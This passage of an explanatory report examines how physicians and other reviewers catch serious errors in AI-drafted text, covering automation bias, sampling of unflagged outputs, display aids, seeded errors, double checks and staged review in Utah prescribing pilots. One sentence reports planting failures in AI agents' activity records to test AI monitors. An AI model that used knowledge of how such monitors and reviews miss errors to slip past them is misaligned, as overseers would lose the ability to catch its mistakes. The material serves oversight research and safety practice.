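Withholding the predictions recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Overall accuracy was 55%, compared with 62% without AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians gave unneeded treatments about as often as without AI, but they still missed 42% of the needed ones, which was a statistically significant increase. Missing a needed treatment may be the more dangerous mistake for these patients.

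Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Seeing predictions for some conditions may also have made those conditions come to mind more easily than the others.

Clinicians who had used decision-support tools at work seemed less affected. Their rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points higher for the others. However, the experienced group was small and also differed from the others in age and training.

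A weakness of the experiment is that every clinician treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the later misses. The two randomly formed AI groups missed needed treatments at almost the same rate. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that withholding wrong predictions prevents unneeded treatments than that withholding them causes clinicians to miss needed ones.

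Still, the result suggests that reviewers may trust unflagged outputs too much. These clinicians knew the AI had abstained, and some may still have taken that as reassurance. A reviewer who sees no flag on a discharge summary has more reason to feel reassured, because the tool is supposed to flag dangerous summaries.

A tool that flags risky outputs could lead reviewers to catch fewer errors overall if they read the unflagged outputs less carefully. Suppose, as an invented example, that physicians reading 1,000 summaries without a tool would catch 50 of the 100 serious errors in them. A tool flags summaries containing 70 of the errors, and the physicians read those more closely and catch 60%, or 42 errors. If they read the unflagged summaries as carefully as before, they catch half of the other 30 errors, for a total of 57. If they read those less carefully and catch only a fifth of the 30,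 the total is 48, two fewer than without the tool.

A tool's recall alone doesn't show whether it makes review safer. A hospital also needs to know how carefully its physicians read the summaries the tool doesn't flag.

### Sampling the outputs that nobody flagged

Low-risk outputs can still contain serious errors. In Metzger's sample, 28% of the 500 translations that looked riskiest had major errors, compared with 1.8% in the lowest-risk fifth of the collection. But the low-risk groups were so large that the bottom 60% of the ranking contained about 37% of all the major errors.

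Metzger could estimate this only because the sample included translations from every part of the ranking. The radiology researchers checked only flagged reports, so they could calculate precision but not recall. Any hospital that reviews only flagged summaries will have the same limitation. If its tool never flags missing allergies, the hospital's records will suggest that these omissions are not a problem.

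Reviewers can check the outputs with the highest risk scores and spend part of their budget on a random sample of the rest. Suppose a hospital produces 12,000 AI summaries a year and its physicians can check 1,200. They check the 1,080 with the highest risk scores and a random 120 of the other 10,920. They find serious errors in 108 of the high-risk summaries and in two of the randomly sampled ones.

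Two out of 120 is about 1.7%, which suggests roughly 182 serious errors among the 10,920 summaries. The tool's recall would then be 108/(108 + 182), or about 37%. Without the sample, the hospital would know only that one check in ten found a serious error, and might think the tool was working well.

An estimate based on two errors is very rough. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to about 640, so recall could be between 14% and 83%. Even if a random sample of n outputs contains no errors, the error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For 120 summaries that is 2.5%, or about 270 bad summaries a year. A hospital that needs a more precise estimate has to check more summaries or combine several years of results.

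Random checks catch fewer errors than checks of the riskiest outputs. Metzger's figures suggest that a check in the lowest-risk fifth is about 15 times less likely to find a major error than a check among the 500 riskiest translations. This is a good reason to keep the share of random checks small, but not to drop them, because their main purpose is to test whether the ranking can be trusted.

The hospital can also sample some low-risk groups more heavily. Under the expected-loss rule, an unflagged summary with an anticoagulant deserves more attention than one without, even if both are equally likely to contain an error. The hospital should still choose summaries at random within each group, and it must account for the different sampling rates when it estimates the total number of errors.

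Reviewers shouldn't choose which summaries to check, because they would probably open the ones that already looked odd and miss errors that look ordinary. Not telling them which summaries are from the random sample would also help. If they knew that the tool had given a summary a low score, they might read it less carefully, and the sample would then make the tool look better than it is.

Reviewers have to keep sampling unflagged summaries after the tool is in use. A new drafting model may make different errors from the old one, and a tool tested on the old model's drafts may not detect them. The number of flags might then fall, which would look like an improvement. Only checks of unflagged summaries could show whether the new model made fewer serious errors or the tool missed more of them.

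## What can a screen show a reviewer to make serious errors visible?

Triage can put the right summary in front of a physician, but a wrong anticoagulant dose in it still looks like any other line. The software that displays the summary can help by scoring the text's quality, highlighting doubtful words, restating the text in another form, linking statements to their sources, or adding a written critique.

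### Quality labels and back-translation

Some of the best evidence comes from physicians who had to judge text they couldn't read. For *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients discharge instructions that Google Translate had put into Chinese. The study used 28 sentences from six real sets of instructions. Three bilingual physicians judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. They rated nine as carrying at least a moderate clinical risk, one of them life-threatening.

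The physicians first decided with only the English and the Chinese. They then saw the same sentences with one of two aids. For 30 physicians, a quality estimation program labelled each translation as consistent with the English, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it. The other 35 saw a back-translation, the Chinese translated back into English, again by Google Translate.

Each decision's score reflected whether it was right and how confident the physician was, so confident mistakes lowered the score most. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the quality labels and from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translations, though the second increase could easily be due to chance.

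The result was reversed for the dangerous translations. The table shows the share of physicians who correctly withheld six of them.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | With quality label | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three medicines | Life-threatening | 80% | 97% |
| Two antibiotics and their doses | High | 53% | 94% |
| Surgeons draining the patient's knee | High | 37% | 91% |
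| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 40% | 89% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 23% | 80% |
| Painkiller, with a warning about drink and driving | Moderate | 43% | 71% |

The program scored general quality, and it rated two of the nine risky translations as consistent with the English. It put both high-risk translations in the middle category, so physicians read that these kept most of the original meaning. A translation can keep most of the meaning and still omit a dose. A physician who handed over only the translations labelled consistent would have withheld seven of the nine risky ones, but many physicians evidently took "most of the meaning" to be good enough. The life-threatening translation had the lowest label, and most physicians withheld it.

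A back-translation shows what the translation changed. If "twice a day" comes back as "every two days", a physician who reads no Chinese can see the error and judge how much harm it would do. The quality label didn't show the error, so physicians couldn't use their medical knowledge to judge it.

But the physicians with back-translations did worse than the label group on adequate translations. Machine-made English can be clumsy, and some physicians may have withheld translations because they distrusted the whole system, without noticing a specific error. After the experiment, the back-translation group rated their confidence in using the system at work at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 in the label group.

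Back-translation can also hide an error. Suppose the system translates "discharge", meaning leaving hospital, with a Chinese word for fluid leaking from a wound. Translating that word back gives "discharge" again, so the physician sees nothing wrong. A correct Chinese translation can also look wrong if the mistake occurs when it is translated back into English.

The tools are now old, and the researchers chose sentences that were likely to cause trouble. They also told the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, which may have made the physicians more lenient.

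### Highlights, critiques and questions

A later experiment compared four aids. For *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) showed 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish 20 pieces of COVID-19 guidance and their Spanish translations. Half the translations were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour, and half needed a bilingual person to check them first. Participants decided once without help and once with one of these aids:

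- Highlights on the Spanish text, coloured by whether a program rated the error minor, major or critical.
- A critique of one or two sentences, written by a language model.
- A back-translation.
- A table of questions about the English text, each with one answer from the English and one from the back-translation. The answers were orange if they matched and blue if they didn't.

For example, if guidance says to isolate for ten days and its translation says two, the question "How long should people isolate?" gets a different answer from each.

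| Aid | Right decisions with the aid | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Critique | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Every aid except highlights clearly improved people's decisions. The questions did significantly better than highlights and critiques, but their lead over back-translation could be due to chance. The poor result for highlights is weak evidence about readers who know the language, because these participants couldn't understand the coloured words.

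Critiques led more people to give up a right answer than any other aid did. Participants still rated critiques as helpful as the questions, at 4.39 out of 5. Someone who can't read Spanish can do little with a critique except accept or reject its verdict, but they can judge a mismatch between two answers for themselves.

A critique may mislead reviewers less if it contradicts itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong AI answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies. It suggests that software could detect and highlight such contradictions.

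### What should a highlight mark?

A language model's own probabilities are the easiest basis for highlighting, but they don't measure how serious an error is, and in one test they didn't help programmers find errors. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, 2023) gave 30 programmers three short coding tasks, each with a flawed solution written by an AI model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens the model had given the lowest probability, and one with highlights on the tokens other programmers were most likely to edit.

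To find the likely edits, the researchers had six people correct each solution beforehand, and highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed. Both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total.

| Highlights | Average time (10-minute limit) | Automated tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 minutes | 38% |
| Improbable tokens | 9.58 minutes | 30% |
| Likely edits | 8.61 minutes | 50% |

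Programmers were significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when improbable tokens were. The advantage over having no highlights was less certain, and the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant.

One solution was meant to convert numbers to base 7 but added an extra "0" to every result. The likely-edit method highlighted only that "0", while the probability method highlighted correct words such as "class" and "return". A model can also give a low probability to a good function name because many other names would be just as good.

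However, the likely-edit highlights came from people's earlier corrections to the same code, so they were close to an answer key. A working tool would have to learn from corrections to other code. The likelihood of an edit also doesn't measure harm. If physicians correct a misspelt clinic name every time but often miss a wrong dose, a tool trained on their edits would highlight the clinic name.

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers, in machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. They then had 24 professional translators correct the translations. Some translators saw no highlights. The others saw highlights based on a trained quality estimation program, the translation model's uncertainty, or passages that earlier translators had agreed to change.

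Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of the critical errors. But most said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several called them distracting. The study had only three translators for each type of highlight in each language, so they could be right and the gain could be partly luck. Still, it would be risky for a hospital to judge such a tool only by asking its physicians whether it helped.

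The highlights based on uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, which seems to contradict the coding experiment. The likely reason is that people had inserted those errors. A translation model will often give a low probability to a "not" that somebody else added, but it may give a high probability to its own mistakes.

### Do people neglect unmarked text?

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring uncertainty within a text, warns designers that highlighting one line might lead a reviewer to assume the other lines are fine. The danger is greatest when a model repeats the same false claim each time it is asked, because methods that look for inconsistency then give the claim a low uncertainty score.

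The coding experiment partly tests whether highlights make people neglect unmarked text. Programmers who saw the likely-edit highlights left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens alone. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that programmers without highlights left about 87% of those same tokens alone. Their rate across all tokens was lower, at 79.3%, but that figure includes the tokens that most needed changing. The highlights seem to have added edits in the marked places without reducing edits elsewhere.

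Uncertainty displays can discourage checking in another way. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open source links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

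People who saw the shading agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no uncertainty information. People who saw the diagram opened source links less often (32% against 56%) and made fewer web searches (25% against 34%). None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

Participants may have taken the diagram for a check that somebody had already done. One saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised the key information. The questions were also very hard, and the model's confidence scores were often too high, so more accurate scores might have improved the results.

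### Missing marks on mammograms

Radiology has the longest record with this problem. Older computer-aided detection software marked places on mammograms where cancer might be. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They deliberately chose many cancers the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the mammograms with the software's marks, and 19 others saw the same mammograms without them.

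| Where the software had put its marks | Cancers recalled with the marks | Cancers recalled without them |
|---|---|---|
| On the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| Nowhere | 21% | 46% |

The first difference could be due to chance, but the other two were statistically significant. They remained so after the researchers excluded six cancers from the analysis that were probably invisible on the images.

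The software usually marked about two places per case, and most of those marks were false alarms. A mammogram with no marks was therefore unusual, and readers may have taken it as good evidence that the woman was healthy. Some readers probably looked less carefully at unmarked mammograms, and others may have dismissed a suspicious area they had noticed because the software hadn't marked it.

The software missed two-thirds of the cancers here, compared with about 30% in an earlier trial where the same readers had used it. Only ten of the 20 readers completed the questionnaire, but five of those ten thought the marks were more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

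Because different people read the mammograms with and without the marks, this experiment can't show that anyone missed a cancer they would have found unaided. The stronger evidence comes from the earlier trial, in which 50 readers each examined 180 cases both ways. The original analysis found no significant average effect, but Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) re-analysed the trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* and found the 14.5-point drop among the six most discerning readers. The drop was on the 15 more difficult cancers, and the other readers' small gain was on the 45 easier ones, most of which the software had marked. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the data, and the drop could plausibly be from 3 to 26 points.

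Marks can also help people find more cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists found 42.1% of cancers with the software and 32.2% without it, although it marked only 16 of the 31 cancers. They also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women with the software and 16.9% without it. The marks made the radiologists more willing to recall women, but hardly any better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Their d′, the signal detection measure of that ability, was about 0.5 with or without the software.

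In ordinary screening, the software may even have made readers worse at telling cancers from healthy cases. Roy and colleagues cite a large study by Fenton and colleagues in which readers scored 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

Moving the warning off the image doesn't solve the problem. For *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) trained 152 volunteers to look for simulated cancers in mammograms. The computer's verdict appeared as a message beside the image, but the computer missed a third of the cancers. In some versions, only images the computer judged suspicious had a message, while in others every image had one, such as "Cancer Absent".

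Volunteers relied too much on the computer more when every image had a message. They missed the fewest cancers when the message said "Cancer Present" and appeared only on suspicious images. The volunteers weren't radiologists, and every group got computer advice, so the experiment can't show whether the best version was better than no advice. But the result is a reason for hospitals not to display "no problems found" above an AI draft. The highlighting tool in Ki's experiment showed a message like this when it had nothing to mark.

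### Links and side-by-side text

A link from a statement to its source can make a check much quicker. In the earlier calculation, the two-minute check of the anticoagulant dose ranked third, preventing 4.5 units of harm per minute. If a link opened the right line of the patient's record and cut the time needed to half a minute, the check would prevent 18 units per minute and rank first.

*HoT* (2025) offers some evidence that highlights save time. It tested coloured highlights that link facts in a question to the same facts in an AI's answer. In the test, 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading problems. Checking took nearly 25% less time with the highlights, but the students also became more likely to believe an answer was right. The study estimates that accuracy would still improve over a realistic mix of answers. In a hospital, though, a similar average could hide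 a few dangerous drafts that people trusted too much.

A link helps only if the reviewer opens it, and in Villavicencio's experiment people often didn't. Some became suspicious of the AI when a link was broken or irrelevant. Such a link is a useful warning about the answer, but a reviewer can't tell from it how serious an error might be.

Showing the source beside the draft lets the reviewer compare them without clicking. If the record's "twice daily" appears next to the draft's "once daily", the physician only has to notice that they differ. The emissions experiment showed that people are fairly good at this kind of matching, but it didn't measure the benefit of the layout. Sarti's results can't measure it either, because all the translators had the source and translation in adjacent columns.

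### Which aids can expose an omission?

Most of these aids start from the words in the draft, which is a problem when the dangerous error is an omission. The table shows the most that each aid could reveal about two of the flaws in the invented discharge summary.

| Aid | Anticoagulant once daily instead of twice | Penicillin allergy missing |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | A lower score, with no reason given | A lower score, with no reason given |
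| Highlight in the draft | "Once daily" marked as doubtful | Nothing to mark |
| Draft restated as a daily timetable | No evening dose | Nothing, unless the form has a space for allergies |
| Link from the draft to the record | The record's "twice daily" | No statement to link from |
| Written critique | The wrong dose, if the model notices it | The missing allergy, if the model notices it |
| Questions drawn from the record | Two different answers | An answer from the record but none from the draft |

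When the physician can already read the draft, the timetable is the closest equivalent to a back-translation. An empty evening column might remind the physician of the intended dose. For the allergy, restating the draft doesn't help unless the physician compares the restatement with the record. Mehandru's physicians had an easier comparison, between two English sentences.

Links and highlights can expose omissions if they run from the record to the draft. Software could mark each allergy, medicine or appointment in the record that has no counterpart in the draft, so the physician would see "penicillin" highlighted if the draft omitted it. But a good summary leaves out most of the record on purpose, so marking everything missing would highlight most of the record.

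A critique can be more selective, but it may claim something is missing when it isn't, as the AI reviewers of scientific papers sometimes did.

Of these aids, questions are the most promising for catching omissions, because they come from the source and so don't depend on what the draft contains. But Ki's experiment didn't report results for omissions separately, and its texts were short. The software generated an average of 2.65 questions per text. At that rate, a record with 400 sentences would produce more than 1,000 questions, far too many for a physician to review in three minutes.

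A hospital could instead choose a few questions in advance, based on how much harm a wrong or missing answer would do. For the invented summary, these might be "What is the patient allergic to?", "How often should the patient take each medicine?" and "When is the next scan?" The software would show the answers from the record and the draft side by side. This would reveal the missing allergy, the wrong dose and the delayed scan, and leave out the ankle sprain. None of the questions would cover the false chest pain, so the physician would still need to read the draft.

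## How can training, procedure and rules direct attention to serious errors?

Showing a physician the record's answers beside the draft's helps only if the physician looks at them. Airports and hospitals were trying to direct people's attention to dangerous mistakes long before AI wrote drafts, so much of the evidence comes from baggage screening, drug dosing and cockpit work.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

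Many airports use threat image projection, which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe as a way to measure how well screeners detect threats. The software occasionally adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb or weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener then learns whether they caught it. Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no such feedback.

The false threats also give screeners more to find, which should counter the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that this effect is mainly a change of threshold. People demand more evidence before they report a rare target, but they are no worse at telling it from other things. Several attempts to correct the threshold failed, but it improved when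 short bursts of practice, with common targets and full feedback, interrupted the search. Volunteers then kept the better threshold when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

The same thing could happen with AI drafts. Suppose 1% of doses are wrong and a physician phones the pharmacy only when a dose seems more likely wrong than right. The evidence has to be 99 times as likely with a wrong dose as with a right one. If the hospital plants enough wrong doses to raise the total to 5%, the evidence has to be only 19 times as likely. The reviewer in the earlier example, with a d′ of 2, would then catch about 32% of wrong doses instead of about 10%, but would raise about 7 false alarms per 1,000 doses instead of fewer than 1. This assumes that physicians adjust to the error rate they experience, as Wolfe's volunteers did.

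Real bombs are so rare that it is hard to show that projection makes screeners catch more of them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, also note that some projected threats look artificial, which may undermine the method. A screener who learns to recognise the fakes could score well and still miss a real bomb.

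Good seeded errors are also hard to write. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a researcher planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the AI models found nearly all of them. To make harder ones, the researcher had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. A hospital's collection of seeded errors would need omissions for the same reason. It would also need to consist mostly of dangerous errors, because physicians who practise on trivial ones, such as misspelt clinic names, may only get better at finding those.

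A wrong dose planted in a draft to test physicians must never reach a patient. If a hospital planted errors in real drafts, the software would have to keep the original text and restore it before the physician's signature took effect. Planting errors only in practice drafts is safer, but physicians then know they are being tested.

Biro's experiment used seeded errors only to measure what physicians missed, and there seems to be no published trial of whether regular seeding helps reviewers of AI text catch more real errors. Even the companies that build the most advanced models have not published measurements of what their own staff miss. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where they work, has planted failures in records of AI agents' activity to test the AI systems that monitor those agents.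 They know of no comparable public test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

### High-alert drugs and second checks

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit organisation, publishes a list of "high-alert" medicines, including anticoagulants, insulin and opioids. A drug is on the list because mistakes with it can do severe harm, whether or not they are common, so the list is based on L in the expected-loss rule and not on p.

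A list like this works even when the physician doesn't suspect an error. An anticoagulant's name appears in the draft whether the dose is right or wrong, so the physician can follow a rule to compare every anticoagulant dose with the record. A missing allergy leaves nothing in the draft to prompt a check, so the list also needs fields that the physician checks in every draft.

Checklists tend to grow because each new incident is a reason to add an item, and people rarely have as good a reason to remove one. In the earlier table, three of the six checks prevented about 98% of the harm. A physician with three minutes and a list of 40 checks would again have to choose which ones to do.

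For the most dangerous drugs, many hospitals require a second nurse to check the dose. In an independent double check, the second nurse calculates the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. If each nurse would miss one error in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. If the first nurse instead says "that's 5 mg, isn't it?", the second may accept most of the first nurse's mistakes, and the pair could miss nearly as many errors as one nurse alone.

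Nurses who double-check a medication dose rarely do so independently of each other. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital. The hospital's rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked independently for only 36 of these (1%). For 92.5%, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check.

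These influenced checks showed no clear benefit over a single check in the number of errors or their potential severity. Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average. Errors were less common and less severe when nurses chose to do a second check that the rules didn't require. Perhaps nurses paid more attention to checks they had chosen, but they may also have chosen to double-check different kinds of doses, and an observational study can't rule that out.

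Having a second person check can help catch errors. In 2018 Douglass and colleagues randomly assigned nurses in a simulated emergency to check drugs alone or in pairs. All of the pairs noticed that they had the wrong vial, compared with 54% of the nurses working alone. Only 33% of pairs and 9% of single nurses caught a dose wrongly calculated from the patient's weight. The sample was small, and the difference for the dosing error could be due to chance.

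A physician who reads an AI draft before the record is much like the influenced second nurse, because they have already seen an answer. To make the check more independent, the physician could look up the anticoagulant dose in the record before reading the draft. Adding a second physician who also starts from the draft may help much less. When Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested people in a simulated cockpit with unreliable automation, crews of two missed problems and followed wrong advice as often as people working alone.

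### What to check first

Reviewers who run out of time don't check whatever they left until last. A reviewer who starts by tidying a summary's headings may never reach the doses, which is worse than sending out an untidy summary.

Microsoft advises teams that evaluate AI output to start with output that people use to decide or act, check that the source supports its claims, and leave writing style for later unless style is the purpose. It advises against starting with failures that wouldn't change what someone does. The checks Microsoft suggests are mostly pass or fail, such as whether a meeting summary presents an unresolved discussion as a decision.

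This advice is sensible, but no trial seems to have randomly assigned reviewers to start with either the consequential fields or the prose. A trial using seeded errors and a time limit would be cheap to run.

Another change of order is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Some recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's advice, and others saw the advice from the start. Those who recorded findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

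Writing down an answer before reading the AI's draft protects people from bad advice partly by making them harder to persuade. This helps when the draft contains a dangerous error, but it doesn't help a physician who misremembers the dose, writes down the wrong one and then dismisses a correct draft. An advantage of looking up the record first is that the physician's first answer then comes from the source rather than from memory.

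Before reading an AI's draft of a discharge summary, a physician could look up just the allergies, the high-alert doses and the date of the next scan, since these are worth the time to check independently. Writing the whole summary first would defeat the purpose of having a draft.

### Teaching reviewers how AI fails

Courses such as the one based on Dakan and Feller's AI Fluency Framework teach people to look for mistakes, but knowing that AI makes mistakes may not be enough to catch one. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Half of the physicians received advice that contained deliberate errors in three of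 the cases.

The physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, so training didn't fully protect them from flawed advice. Because everyone in the experiment had taken the course, the results can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

Skitka and colleagues taught some participants specifically about automation bias and the errors it causes. These participants followed the automation's wrong instructions less often than the others, but missed just as many problems that the automation failed to report. If the same is true of AI drafts, a course on automation bias might help physicians catch a wrong anticoagulant dose but not a missing allergy. The study is old and concerned cockpit instruments, but it is a reason to teach omissions separately, with a list of what the document should contain.

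Experiencing failures may work better than being told about them. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who met wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could be wrong, though even they didn't check everything they should have.

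This result supports training with seeded errors, but the evidence is limited because it comes from only 24 people in a laboratory. In Business Today, a partner at the consultancy KPMG in India recommends practice cases with seeded errors because junior analysts used to learn judgment by doing routine work and having it corrected, and AI now does much of that work. Practice cases could replace some of the lost experience, but the article offers no data on how well they work.

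### Loosening review in stages

A new AI system has no record of errors from which to estimate p. Reviewers can check everything at first, then check less as evidence builds up. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot of this kind with a Nolla Health app that prescribes acne medicine without a doctor's visit.

The pilot limits the possible harm before any review. The app can choose from only eight medicines, all creams or gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The pilot excludes severe acne. It also excludes some patients at higher risk, such as those who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

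In Utah's pilot of an AI prescribing app, a physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The app then issues prescriptions by itself, and physicians review every one afterwards, up to about the 500th patient. After that, they review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports weekly reviews, while HealthDay reports a monthly review of at least 10%. Accounts also differ on whether the middle stage covers 400 or 500 patients.

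Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises the company's agreement with the state. To move to the next stage, the app must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases. It also must not miss any "hard stops", which are patients who shouldn't get the drug and should be sent straight to a physician.

The agreement rate treats all disagreements alike, so a disagreement over two equally good creams counts as much as one over a dangerous prescription. Only the hard-stop rule depends on severity, and it allows no failures.

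Even a perfect result leaves room for doubt. As with a random sample that contains no errors, the true rate after n clean cases could still be as high as about 3/n. The exact limit, at 95% confidence, is the rate p at which the probability of n clean cases, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 cases the limit is about 3%. The formula holds only if reviewers would have noticed every harmful error. If they would have noticed only some, the limit has to be divided by the fraction they would have noticed. The last column uses one-third, roughly the share of errors that physicians caught in Biro's experiment.

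| Cases reviewed, with no harmful error found | Highest plausible rate if reviewers catch every error | If they catch one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.7% |

These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. But reviewers can't learn much about rare errors from a clean record. If one prescription in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer who checked 500 would have a 61% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

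The hard stops have a similar problem, because only patients who should be refused can test them. If the first 100 patients included five of these and the app stopped all five, it could still plausibly miss up to 45% of such patients in the long run. The state could get a better estimate by submitting invented patients whom the app should refuse, which is another use for seeded errors.

The calculation also assumes that later patients and software versions resemble the ones already tested. A major update to the model should restart the count, or at least return the app to an earlier stage for a while.

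This level of uncertainty may be acceptable for acne cream. Utah sets stricter conditions when more is at stake. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. A physician must review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and must agree more than 99% of the time before the pilot moves to monthly random samples. Another company's prescription-renewal pilot starts with the lower-risk drugs on its list of about 148, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

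The choice of reviewer also matters. In an earlier Utah pilot, the AI's renewal decisions generally matched physicians' judgment over the first five months, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and the physicians worked for the company. In the acne pilot, a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews.

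A hospital could use the same stages for discharge summaries, but with different numbers. Reviewing a prescription after the patient has it is tolerable when the likely harm is dry skin, but a wrong anticoagulant dose might cause a stroke before anyone reviews it. Summaries with high-alert drugs might therefore always have to stay in the first stage.

### What laws and professional rules require

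Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret output correctly, and override and stop the systems. It also contains the requirement mentioned earlier about awareness of automation bias. Skitka's results suggest that such awareness may prevent some errors but not others.

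The article makes oversight depend on the stakes. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The article also makes an independent double check a legal requirement for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, where a mistake could lead to the arrest of the wrong person. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

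These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. A tool that only drafts discharge summaries may not count as high-risk.

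The American Bar Association gives lawyers more specific guidance. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), it advises that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the AI tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read them all after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding it accurate. That is close to Utah's approach, with the lawyer deciding when the evidence is sufficient. Even with a tested tool, a lawyer must check the citations in an AI-drafted court filing, because lawyers have a separate duty not to mislead the court.

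The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. The opinion gives no figure for how large the test should be. By the formula above, a lawyer who checked 20 contracts and found no serious error could still be using a tool that makes serious errors in one contract in seven.

### Does a human check protect patients or shift blame?

A reviewer's signature shows who is responsible for a document, whether or not the review made it safer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

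Utah's acne prescriptions show how this could happen. Nolla's chief executive told the *Los Angeles Times* that each prescription will carry a clinician's name, although no person writes it. The state's agreement does not shield the company or its clinicians from liability.

The KPMG partner warns that when a team's workload grows from 50 decisions a day to 500, review can become approval without anyone deciding that it should. An opinion article on Mondaq describes a similar pressure on lawyers. Their clients may expect lower fees because AI saves time, so lawyers have less time to check each filing but remain responsible for every one. The article recommends focusing human review on the highest-risk output and budgeting enough time for it.

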